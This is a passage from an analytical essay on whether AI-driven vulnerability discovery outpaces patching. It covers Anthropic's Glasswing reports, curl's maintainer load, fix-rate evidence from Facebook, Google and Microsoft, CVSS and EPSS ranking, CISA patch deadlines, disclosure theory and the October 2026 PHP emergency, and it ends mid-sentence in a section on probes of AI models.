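The reported flaws in the November column include some unconfirmed ones, so each number is not necessarily part of the one above it. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for everything it had. Only 1,862 reports had gone through an outside firm first, which left about 4,100 confirmed findings that had not yet gone out by that route. Some of these are duplicates or flaws that the maintainers will never fix, but Anthropic says that many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

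There are therefore two queues, one at Anthropic and one at the projects. The second is easy to calculate. In the 164 days between the two dates, the totals rose by 3,491 reports and 532 patches, or about 650 reports and 100 patches a month. If reports arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and maintainers patch flaws at a rate $\mu$, then the number still open after $t$ months is

$$Q(t)=Q_0+(\lambda-\mu)t$$

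where $Q_0$ is the number open at the start. Here the queue grows by about 550 a month, and it roughly tripled between May and November. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws on 2 November, maintainers would still have needed nearly four years to clear the queue at that pace. Yet the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled over the same period, from 6% to 12%. Somebody who followed only that percentage would think the maintainers were catching up.

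Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the November totals, so maintainers received more than 650 reports a month. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked most of the 4,458 open reports before they were sent, so they can't all be counted as dangerous flaws, but maintainers still have to read each one to find out whether it is correct.

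In May, Anthropic wrote that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure can only include flaws that had already been patched. In the same update, Anthropic reported that several maintainers were badly overstretched and that some had asked it to slow down.

### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project since April and has a low opinion of it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, while the dashboard lists 629. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and November, while maintainers fixed only 15 more.

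VulnCheck's number comes from a different record, Anthropic's public ledger. Each of the ledger's 7,349 entries begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. The hash reveals nothing by itself, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic did not change the details. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window (the waiting period before publication) closes.

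A flaw that maintainers have patched most likely keeps the status "disclosed" in the ledger until its window closes. Anthropic does not state this, but the numbers fit this explanation well. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger lists 4,866 findings as reported to maintainers and 217 as fixed. These add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total for all reported flaws. The other 412 of the 629 patched flaws would then be among the 4,866. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the two records, also treats the 217 as part of the 629.

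Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the dashboard had 421 patches and the ledger 202. Since then the dashboard has added 208 and the ledger 15, so the claim that fixing had almost stopped is very probably wrong. VulnCheck also compares the fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which no maintainer has ever seen. A fairer comparison is with the 5,087 reports. The dashboard's 629 patches are 12% of those, which is still low.

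Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. The ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Garrity had warned in September that the longer Anthropic held its findings, the more often somebody else would find and fix the same flaw first, and 18 flaws in the ledger already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. The dashboard's 94.2% true-positive rate is also less impressive than it looks, because it covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had reviewed and includes known flaws and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

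Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Of the findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of the cases they reviewed. Anthropic says the firms take each project's own rules into account, but a firm's confirmation seems to be a poor guide to what maintainers, who know the code, consider serious.

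Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Both can miss patches that projects released without announcing them, though Anthropic uses Claude to look for these. The counts also don't measure whether anyone installed the patches.

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 CVE-numbered flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It might equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Nobody can tell which, just as nobody can tell whether a patient who is well ten years after cancer surgery needed the operation.

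### How curl's maintainers spend their time

Curl, a program that transfers data over networks, has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. Its security team has seven members, including him (Stenberg, 2026).

For years curl paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real vulnerability. During 2025, people increasingly used AI to write reports that looked professional but were worthless. In his October talk, Stenberg dissects one that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened, with invented output from a debugging tool as evidence. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the money gave people too strong a reason to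 make problems up.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports then got better, in March, and that worthless ones were no longer a problem. But the number of reports kept rising. By May the team was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

A good report takes longer to deal with than a bad one, because nobody can dismiss it at a glance. Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and write a public advisory. He also has to discuss all of this with the person who reported it and the rest of the team. He estimates that each report takes hours to days, and says that once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. If each report took one working day, seven a week would occupy more than one full-time person.

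Much of this effort goes into reports that turn out not to describe a vulnerability. In one week described in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Many of the rest were ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Anthropic's reports were no more reliable. Poireault writes that curl received 45 of them, and that of the 34 Stenberg had discussed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were low-severity ones. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were still awaiting a decision.

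This is hard to reconcile with a 94.2% rate of true positives, but three differences probably explain most of the discrepancy. Curl seems to have received reports that no outsider had checked. The firms count a bug as real even if it falls outside what the project tries to defend against, whereas curl does not. And curl's code is among the most closely examined, so it has fewer flaws left to find.

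In May, Stenberg wrote that his wife had for the first time said she was worried about his working hours. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) says this may have been the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and return to improving the program. No emergency arose during the break. Paying customers kept their support, but no worried company bought a support contract.

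Later events make the pause look a little riskier. In the autumn the team received a report of a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021, and brought forward a release to fix it and 21 lesser flaws. If the report had arrived in early July, it would have waited a month. Since 26 October, according to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, instead of through its private process.

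Few projects have curl's resources. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some now get hundreds at once, often from people who cannot answer questions about what they sent. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, says that grants alone will not solve the problem, and he welcomes help with triage.

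### Patches that nobody has installed

Maintainers usually cannot install a patch on other people's computers. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose scanner had found an old, vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows computer. The company asked him to update it, but he could not. Thousands of Windows applications include their own copy of the library, and only the maker of the application that had installed this copy could safely replace it. He advised the company to find out which application that was.

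A known flaw can stay unfixed even after a patch is available, as happened at the American credit bureau Equifax. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, released a patch for a critical flaw. Equifax told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours and ran a scan for vulnerable systems, but the scan missed one. Attackers got in through that system in May and took the personal data of about 147 million people.

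Organisations normally take months to patch known flaws. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that they took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that 8% were still unpatched after a year. Bitsight, which examines organisations' internet-facing systems from outside, reported longer delays the same year, with a median of 174 days for flaws under attack and 621 days for others. The two companies looked at different organisations, so it is not surprising that their estimates differ. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

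Some of this delay is reasonable. A patch can break other software, so a hospital or a bank will test it first, and some machines can only be restarted a few times a year. Mitigation matters a great deal in the meantime. Anthropic's advice in May included requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs, because these measures work even if a patch arrives late.

### What gets a finding fixed

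Facebook learned in the 2010s that how a finding reaches a programmer can matter more than how accurate it is. Its static analyser, Infer, looks for bugs such as a program trying to use data that is not there. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes the tool's first deployment. Infer ran overnight and produced a list of possible bugs, and the team assigned 20 or 30 of them to the developers it thought could best fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

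The team then ran Infer whenever a developer submitted a change for review, and posted its warnings as comments on the new code. The share of bugs fixed rose to over 70%, though the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same. Distefano and colleagues say this is because developers still have the code they just wrote in mind, and nobody has to work out whom to ask.

This was not a controlled experiment, and the bugs were different. Those on the overnight list were in code already in use, so a developer might reasonably have thought that a bug nobody had complained about could wait. That probably explains some of the difference, but it can hardly explain a rise from nearly nothing to 70%.

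Google had a similar experience on a larger scale during a week in 2009, when hundreds of its engineers set out to deal with warnings from an analyser called FindBugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that they reviewed 3,954 warnings and thought 44% of them worth a bug report, but developers fixed only 16%.

Google later required analysers that comment on code during review to keep their "effective false positives" below 10%. A warning counts as one if the developer sees it and takes no action, even if the warning is correct. Reviewers can click "not useful" on a warning, and if they do so too often, Google switches the analyser off until its authors improve it. Checks that stop a program from being built must have practically no false positives.

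At least 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports that curl had discussed, or 56%, would fail this test. But the limit may be too strict for security. The logic of the treatment threshold implies that a report is worth reading if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm it could prevent, outweighs the time it takes. For a flaw in thirty billion installations, even a small chance could be enough if the maintainer has time to spare. When the queue is growing, though, time spent on false alarms delays work on real flaws.

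In a pilot, GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, and its owner, Microsoft, put most of their effort into checking AI findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a specific fix before contacting the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project.

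By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. One maintainer of ImageMagick, a program for editing images, said that just reading and understanding a security report normally took 30 minutes to an hour, and that these reports were much faster to deal with. Microsoft used the same tool on Linux, and *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 fixes accepted into the Linux code.

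| Programme | Reports to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open source | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft, Linux | 59 | 38 | 64% |

The comparison favours the smaller programmes because the pilot's six projects all came from a GitHub funding scheme, Linux has many paid developers, and no project in either programme faced thousands of reports. Still, the difference is large and is consistent with what Facebook and Google found. Microsoft also applies the lesson to its own software. It says it sends confirmed findings to developers as alerts inside the tools they already use.

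Checking on this scale would be expensive, but a large technology company could afford it. Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects. At two days per project, one person would need about 1,360 working days, or six years. If all seven researchers spent those two days on each project, the total would be about 43 person-years. Demand is also rising. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are sending private reports through GitHub at a record rate.

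### Are AI-written patches closing the gap?

AI models can both find flaws and write patches for them. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and they patched 43 of these. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. In October 2025 Google DeepMind said that its system CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that a person had reviewed each one.

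Companies that own the code they are fixing have since patched flaws much faster. According to Anthropic's May update, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to the companies fixing their own software, whereas the open-source fixes depended mostly on volunteers and on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and allows a set time for a fix before publishing. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after testing it with Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not say how many flaws its business customers found, so the share they patched is unknown. But AI is probably closing the gap between finding and fixing flaws for organisations that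 control their own code and can pay people to review patches.

It had not done so for open-source projects by November. Stenberg said in October that reports rarely came with a fix. Two days later Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner, a free service. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the scanner sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its findings. Maintainers have to request the scan and check the results themselves, so VulnCheck objects that the service shifts validation onto them. The scanner is too new to judge by the November totals.

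A proposed fix also saves less time than one might expect. Suppose that writing the patch takes a share $f$ of the work on each flaw. If AI did all of that part, the same people could deal with

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as many flaws as before. If $f$ is 20%, that is only 1.25 times as many. To keep up with 650 reports a month instead of 100, maintainers who are already working at full capacity would need to get rid of about 85% of the work on each one. At curl, where the fix is usually the quick part, $f$ must be far smaller than that. Someone also has to review the new patch, since a bad one can leave the flaw open or break the program for people who depend on it.

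Automating the work of confirming flaws would save more time. AI tools already help by writing small programs that a maintainer can run to reproduce a flaw. But Stenberg finds that, although the tools are great at spotting bugs, they are still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security, and that judgement takes up much of his time.

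## How do security teams choose which flaws to fix and when to publish them?

Attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers record, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck's count for the year, which the French site Clubic reported in November 2026. A team that cannot fix everything can therefore prevent most attacks if it can identify and fix the few flaws that attackers are likely to use.

The number of flaws that need fast action is growing. FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast in mid-2026 that the year would bring about 66,000 new CVE entries, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). By mid-November there were more than 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. The forecast was reassuring about workload because the share of flaws that need fast action had stayed steady, but if that share holds while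 the total doubles, the number of urgent flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, about 1,400 flaws would be attacked, compared with fewer than 700 at the 2025 total. Some of the new entries are old flaws that cataloguers added late, so the real increase may be smaller.

### Three ways of ranking flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions about how hard the flaw is to use and what an attacker would gain, and each answer has a number. In version 3.1, the score for most flaws is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

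$$\text{impact}=6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

$$\text{exploitability}=8.22\times V\times X\times P\times U$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The other four letters stand for where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access it needs and whether a user has to do something. If anyone on the internet can use a flaw without an account or a user's help, and the flaw does the most damage possible to all three, the parts are 5.9 and 3.9 and the score is 9.8. If the attacker must already be on the machine, the score falls to 8.4.

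The formula leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes this criticism in *BOD 22-01* and adds that attackers often combine several flaws with lower scores. Individual raters are also inconsistent. In a 2024 study, Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 people to score the same flaws a second time, and 68% of them changed some severity ratings.

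The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its statistical model is trained on past attacks and uses facts such as the type of flaw, the vendor and whether attack code is public. FIRST updates the scores daily. They cover attacks anywhere in the world, so a flaw with a high score may pose no danger to a company that has switched off the affected feature.

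CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. To be included, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedial action, such as a patch. The last condition resembles Wilson and Jungner's demand that a treatment exist before screening begins. The condition is reasonable for a list that people must act on, but it means the catalogue can leave out a flaw under attack because nobody knows what to do about it.

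### How accurate are the rankings?

In 2014 Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared flaws that attackers had used with similar ones they had not. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. Public attack code was a much better guide, and the sale of an attack on criminal markets was better still.

FIRST's comparison for October 2023 covered 139,473 flaws, of which 3,852 came under attack within 30 days. "Coverage" and "efficiency" are the same measures as sensitivity and positive predictive value in the earlier medical example. Simple arithmetic gives the figures in the random row.

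| Rule for what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 57% | 57% | 3% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3% | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule misses more of the attacked flaws than the CVSS rule, but it requires about a twentieth of the work. The catalogue had only about 1,000 entries at the time, so it can't have included more than about a quarter of the 3,852 attacked flaws. Its entries are nearly always correct, but they appear only after somebody has been attacked.

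I would expect EPSS to do worse on brand-new flaws than this table suggests.

Many of the flaws attacked in a given month were also attacked the month before, so they are easy to predict, but a new flaw has no such history. The tools also rank the same flaws very differently, as Viktoria Koscinski and colleagues found in 2025 when they compared four scoring systems, including CVSS and EPSS, on 600 Microsoft flaws.

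Even an imperfect ranking helps a great deal when a team can't fix every flaw. Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and the team has time to fix 100. If it chooses at random, it will fix 1.4 of those 14 on average. If it uses a ranking that puts 60% of the 14 in the top 100, it will fix about 8. It would have to fix 600 flaws at random to do as well.

About 92 of those 100 fixes still go to flaws that nobody would have attacked. Making all 100 is worthwhile if an attack would cost more than about 12 times as much as a fix. Each of the 900 flaws left open has about a 0.6% chance of being attacked, so fixing one is worthwhile only if an attack would cost more than about 160 times as much as the fix, as a serious break-in often does.

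The example also assumes that the team installs patches quickly enough. According to CISA, 42% of the flaws that attackers ever use are in use on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. A team that takes a month to install a patch is relying on the chance that the first attack hits somebody else.

### The American federal rules

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. A 2019 directive used CVSS ratings to set deadlines, giving agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones. Directive 22-01, from November 2021, created the catalogue and gave agencies two weeks to fix each flaw in it, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these deadlines, and the security company runZero says CISA occasionally allowed only one or three days,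 for reasons that were "always a little mysterious".

In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced both directives with Directive 26-04, which makes the reasoning explicit. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reproduces the text. An agency asks whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. The answers determine the deadline, as CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out:

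| Can outsiders reach it? | Can attackers automate it? | Not in catalogue, partial control | Not in catalogue, total control | In catalogue, partial control | In catalogue, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
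| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check |

The "check" is a search for signs that an attacker has already got in, since a patch does not remove an intruder. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes a recommended timetable in which staff preserve evidence before they apply the patch, ideally within a day, and write a report within three days.

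Under the new rules, agencies have only three days to fix the most dangerous exposed flaws, and this deadline no longer depends on someone having used the flaw in an attack. The rules also let agencies leave some flaws until the next major upgrade, which could be years away. This is worrying because CISA itself warns that attackers combine flaws, so somebody who gets in another way could then use an unfixed flaw on an internal system. If CISA learns of such an attack, it adds the flaw to the catalogue and the deadline drops to 14 days, but by then the first victim has already been attacked.

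There is no evidence yet on how well agencies meet these deadlines, because the full timetable applies only from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. Under the old directive, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline (SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). CISA said in 2023 that agencies fixed flaws in the catalogue an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. This suggests that the catalogue changed what agencies did, although CISA was assessing its own policy.

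The trend is worse elsewhere. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of catalogue flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners. Most of these organisations are not federal agencies, so they have no duty to follow the catalogue.

### Living with an open flaw

Directive 22-01 required an agency to take a system off the network if it could not patch a flaw in the catalogue in time. CISA granted no waivers, but it accepted isolation as a form of removal, so an agency could keep a system running if it cut off nearly all access to it. CISA noted that systems nobody can update are often old ones that an agency can least do without, so isolation may be the only practical choice.

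Directive 26-04 builds this kind of mitigation into its deadlines. For example, an agency has three days to fix a flaw on a public website if the flaw is not in the catalogue but gives attackers total control and can be exploited by automated attacks. If the agency disconnects the site from the internet, the deadline is 60 days.

Disabling the vulnerable feature disrupts the service less, but it works only if people know exactly which feature to disable. During the PHP emergency described below, people who had not yet received a patch shared settings that blocked some uploads. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the reply of Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". She knew the details but could not reveal them, so administrators had to either trust her or rely on a stopgap they could not test.

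An organisation can also formally accept a risk. In the American government, a senior official authorises each system to operate and is accountable for the remaining risks, and the agency keeps a dated plan for dealing with known weaknesses. Companies often have a similar procedure, in which a manager signs an exception. Accepting the risk can be sensible when the flaw is minor and the machine is due for replacement. But like active surveillance of a tumour, it depends on somebody checking again, so an exception without an expiry date is little different from forgetting about the flaw.

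### Does finding flaws help at all?

All these procedures are based on the assumption that finding a flaw is useful. In a 2004 paper, "Is finding security holes a good idea?", the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued that it might not be. Once a finder publishes a flaw, attackers can use it against everybody who hasn't installed the patch. If the finder had left it alone, attackers might never have discovered it.

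Let $P$ be the loss from attacks after publication, $S$ the loss from secret attacks before it, and $r$ the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw independently. Finding and publishing the flaw costs $P$. Leaving it alone costs $r(S+P)$ on average, because an attacker who finds it first uses it secretly until somebody notices, and publication follows anyway. Publishing is therefore better when

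$$r>\frac{P}{P+S}$$

This has the same form as the treatment threshold, with publication as the treatment. If the two losses are equal, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 50% to justify publishing. If attacks after publication do four times as much damage as secret ones, perhaps because attackers have to use a flaw sparingly to keep it secret, the chance has to exceed 80%.

Publication could still be worthwhile if each fix brought a program closer to having no flaws. Rescorla examined public records of flaws in several operating systems and could not rule out that people were finding them at a constant rate. A constant rate would suggest that the supply of flaws was so large that removing a few made little difference.

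Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied in 2006 with better data from the operating system OpenBSD. They traced each flaw reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it. This let them separate flaws in the original code from flaws added later, which can hide a decline. Reports of flaws in the original code did become less frequent, but slowly, and half of those flaws survived for at least 2.6 years. The decline could also have come from people searching less hard over time. Other projects may not see the same decline, since few take as much care over security as OpenBSD.

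Estimates of $r$ vary widely. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 public records and estimated a yearly rate of 15 to 20%. If these rates held for ten years, the chance of rediscovery would be 44% at 5.7% a year and 80% at 15%. These estimates could support either side. They also count discovery by anybody, while Rescorla's argument depends on discovery by attackers.

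AI has probably raised the chance of rediscovery, because many people can now run similar models on the same code. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Another 
sign of rediscovery is that 18 flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 fixes in the ledger in September, the rediscovery rate would be about 9% within months. That estimate could be too low, because it leaves out cases in which a second finder came later or kept quiet. It could also be too high, because programmers sometimes remove a flaw while changing something else, so some of the 18 patches may have been accidental.

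A higher $r$ weakens Rescorla's case, but his other premise now looks stronger. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox, a browser experts had examined for decades, suggest that there were many more flaws than people thought. The decline that Ozment and Schechter measured may have been due to the searchers' limits as well as the quality of the code, and a new tool can reverse it. AI may also raise $P$ if attackers can exploit a published flaw before most users install the patch.

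On balance, the 2026 evidence favours looking for flaws in widely used software with active maintainers. Attackers have a strong incentive to look there too, and the maintainers can fix the flaws that are found. The case is much weaker for an abandoned program, because publishing a flaw tells everyone about it but may protect only the few users who can stop using the program.

### How long should a finder wait?

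Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it at once. In the 2010s, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for serious flaws, made 90 days the usual wait before publication.

The argument for a deadline is that maintainers have little reason to hurry without one. In a 2010 study of software vendors, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Users also benefit from knowing about a flaw the vendor won't fix, because they can isolate or replace the system, and secrecy doesn't protect them if an attacker already knows about the flaw.

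The argument against disclosure deadlines is that they do not add maintainers. A large company can move engineers to an urgent flaw, but a volunteer with forty reports has to choose which to fix in time. If the deadline passes without a patch, publication helps attackers and leaves most users with nothing to install.

From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will shorten its limits considerably:

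| | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |

Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days, which may be extended by seven more. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

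A shorter limit makes sense if other people will soon find the same flaw. But maintainers had patched only about an eighth of Anthropic's reports by November, so many of the new deadlines will pass without a fix unless the company sends fewer reports or does more of the work itself. Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where it can, and to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. The drawback of pacing is that findings Anthropic hasn't yet reported have no deadline, because the countdown starts only when it reports them.

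A deadline also has little effect if the finder doesn't keep to it. Garrity noted in June that ten findings in the ledger had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and that another 168 would reach it within a month. Waiting may have been kinder to the maintainers, but those who expect extensions will take the next deadline less seriously.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 its first outside security audit in several years found a flaw that nobody knew how to turn into a serious attack. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the developers could not agree on a fix. Some options would have broken existing programs, and others would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix,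 so work stopped and restarted for months.

In 2026 researchers at the company Calif, working with AI, showed that this flaw and a second one could let an attacker take over a server. Both flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. The researchers and the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the language's development, then arranged for the largest web hosts to install fixes before the public release on 21 October (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

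The last few days before the release went badly. Amazon later found that someone had tried to use the flaws against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Word of the flaws leaked the day before the release (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

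Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. Amazon's finding of a single attempt gives Lorenc some support, but it is weak grounds for shipping before everyone else, because an early fix protects only one company's customers and gives attackers a hint about a flaw that others haven't fixed yet.

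Leaks are hard to avoid when many people have to know about a flaw before it is published. If 100 organisations receive advance notice and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Telling fewer organisations would make a leak less likely but leave more websites unprotected on the day the flaw is published.

By the time the patches came out, companies and governments had taken hundreds of websites offline. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell that it had installed (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026)). Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws widely soon afterwards, but no wave of break-ins followed. As of late October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of any breach, and as far as he could tell, none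 of the publicly available attack code worked.

By December people were asking whether the industry had overreacted, judging by the title of Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Fast patching cannot fully explain why there were so few break-ins, because a great many servers were still unpatched at the end of October and attackers had not broken into those in large numbers either. The difficulty of using the flaws probably mattered more. But nobody could have known on 21 October how long that difficulty would hold attackers back, and a few hours offline does little harm to most websites. When a third flaw turned up that needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings, PHP's developers left it for a routine release rather than an emergency fix (Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

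The two years before the emergency are the better argument for deadlines. With no date to meet, the developers had in effect accepted the risk without anybody deciding to, and the foundation itself called the delay "a structural failure" (Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*). A 90-day limit in 2024 might have forced them to release an imperfect fix that broke some programs. It might also have led to the flaw being published without a fix, although nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Once they had a fixed date in 2026, the same small group of volunteers and contractors delivered patches for four versions of the language.

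## Is detection ahead of repair in AI models?

Detection is ahead of repair for some faults in AI models, but the gap is smaller than it first appears because the detectors are often unreliable too. PHP's developers knew their patch would close the flaw on every server that installed it. AI developers are rarely that sure of a repair. They can alter a model's internal activity while it runs, or train the model further, but either change may fail in situations they did not test.

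### A probe that did better than its model

Sanjay Basu, an American physician, and colleagues tested the gap directly in *Interpretability without actionability*, published in March 2026. They gave AI models 400 short medical cases, written as patients' messages or notes about patients, and asked them to decide whether each case involved a danger that required action. A panel of doctors judged 144 cases dangerous and 256 harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the dangerous cases (45%), along with 40 of the harmless ones.

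The researchers then trained probes on Qwen's internal activity at each of its 28 layers. The best probe had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen dangerous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect probe would give 100%.

Basu and colleagues subtract 45% from 98% and describe a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But these are different kinds of measure. Sensitivity depends on how readily a test raises the alarm, whereas AUROC covers every possible cut-off. For a test that only answers yes or no,

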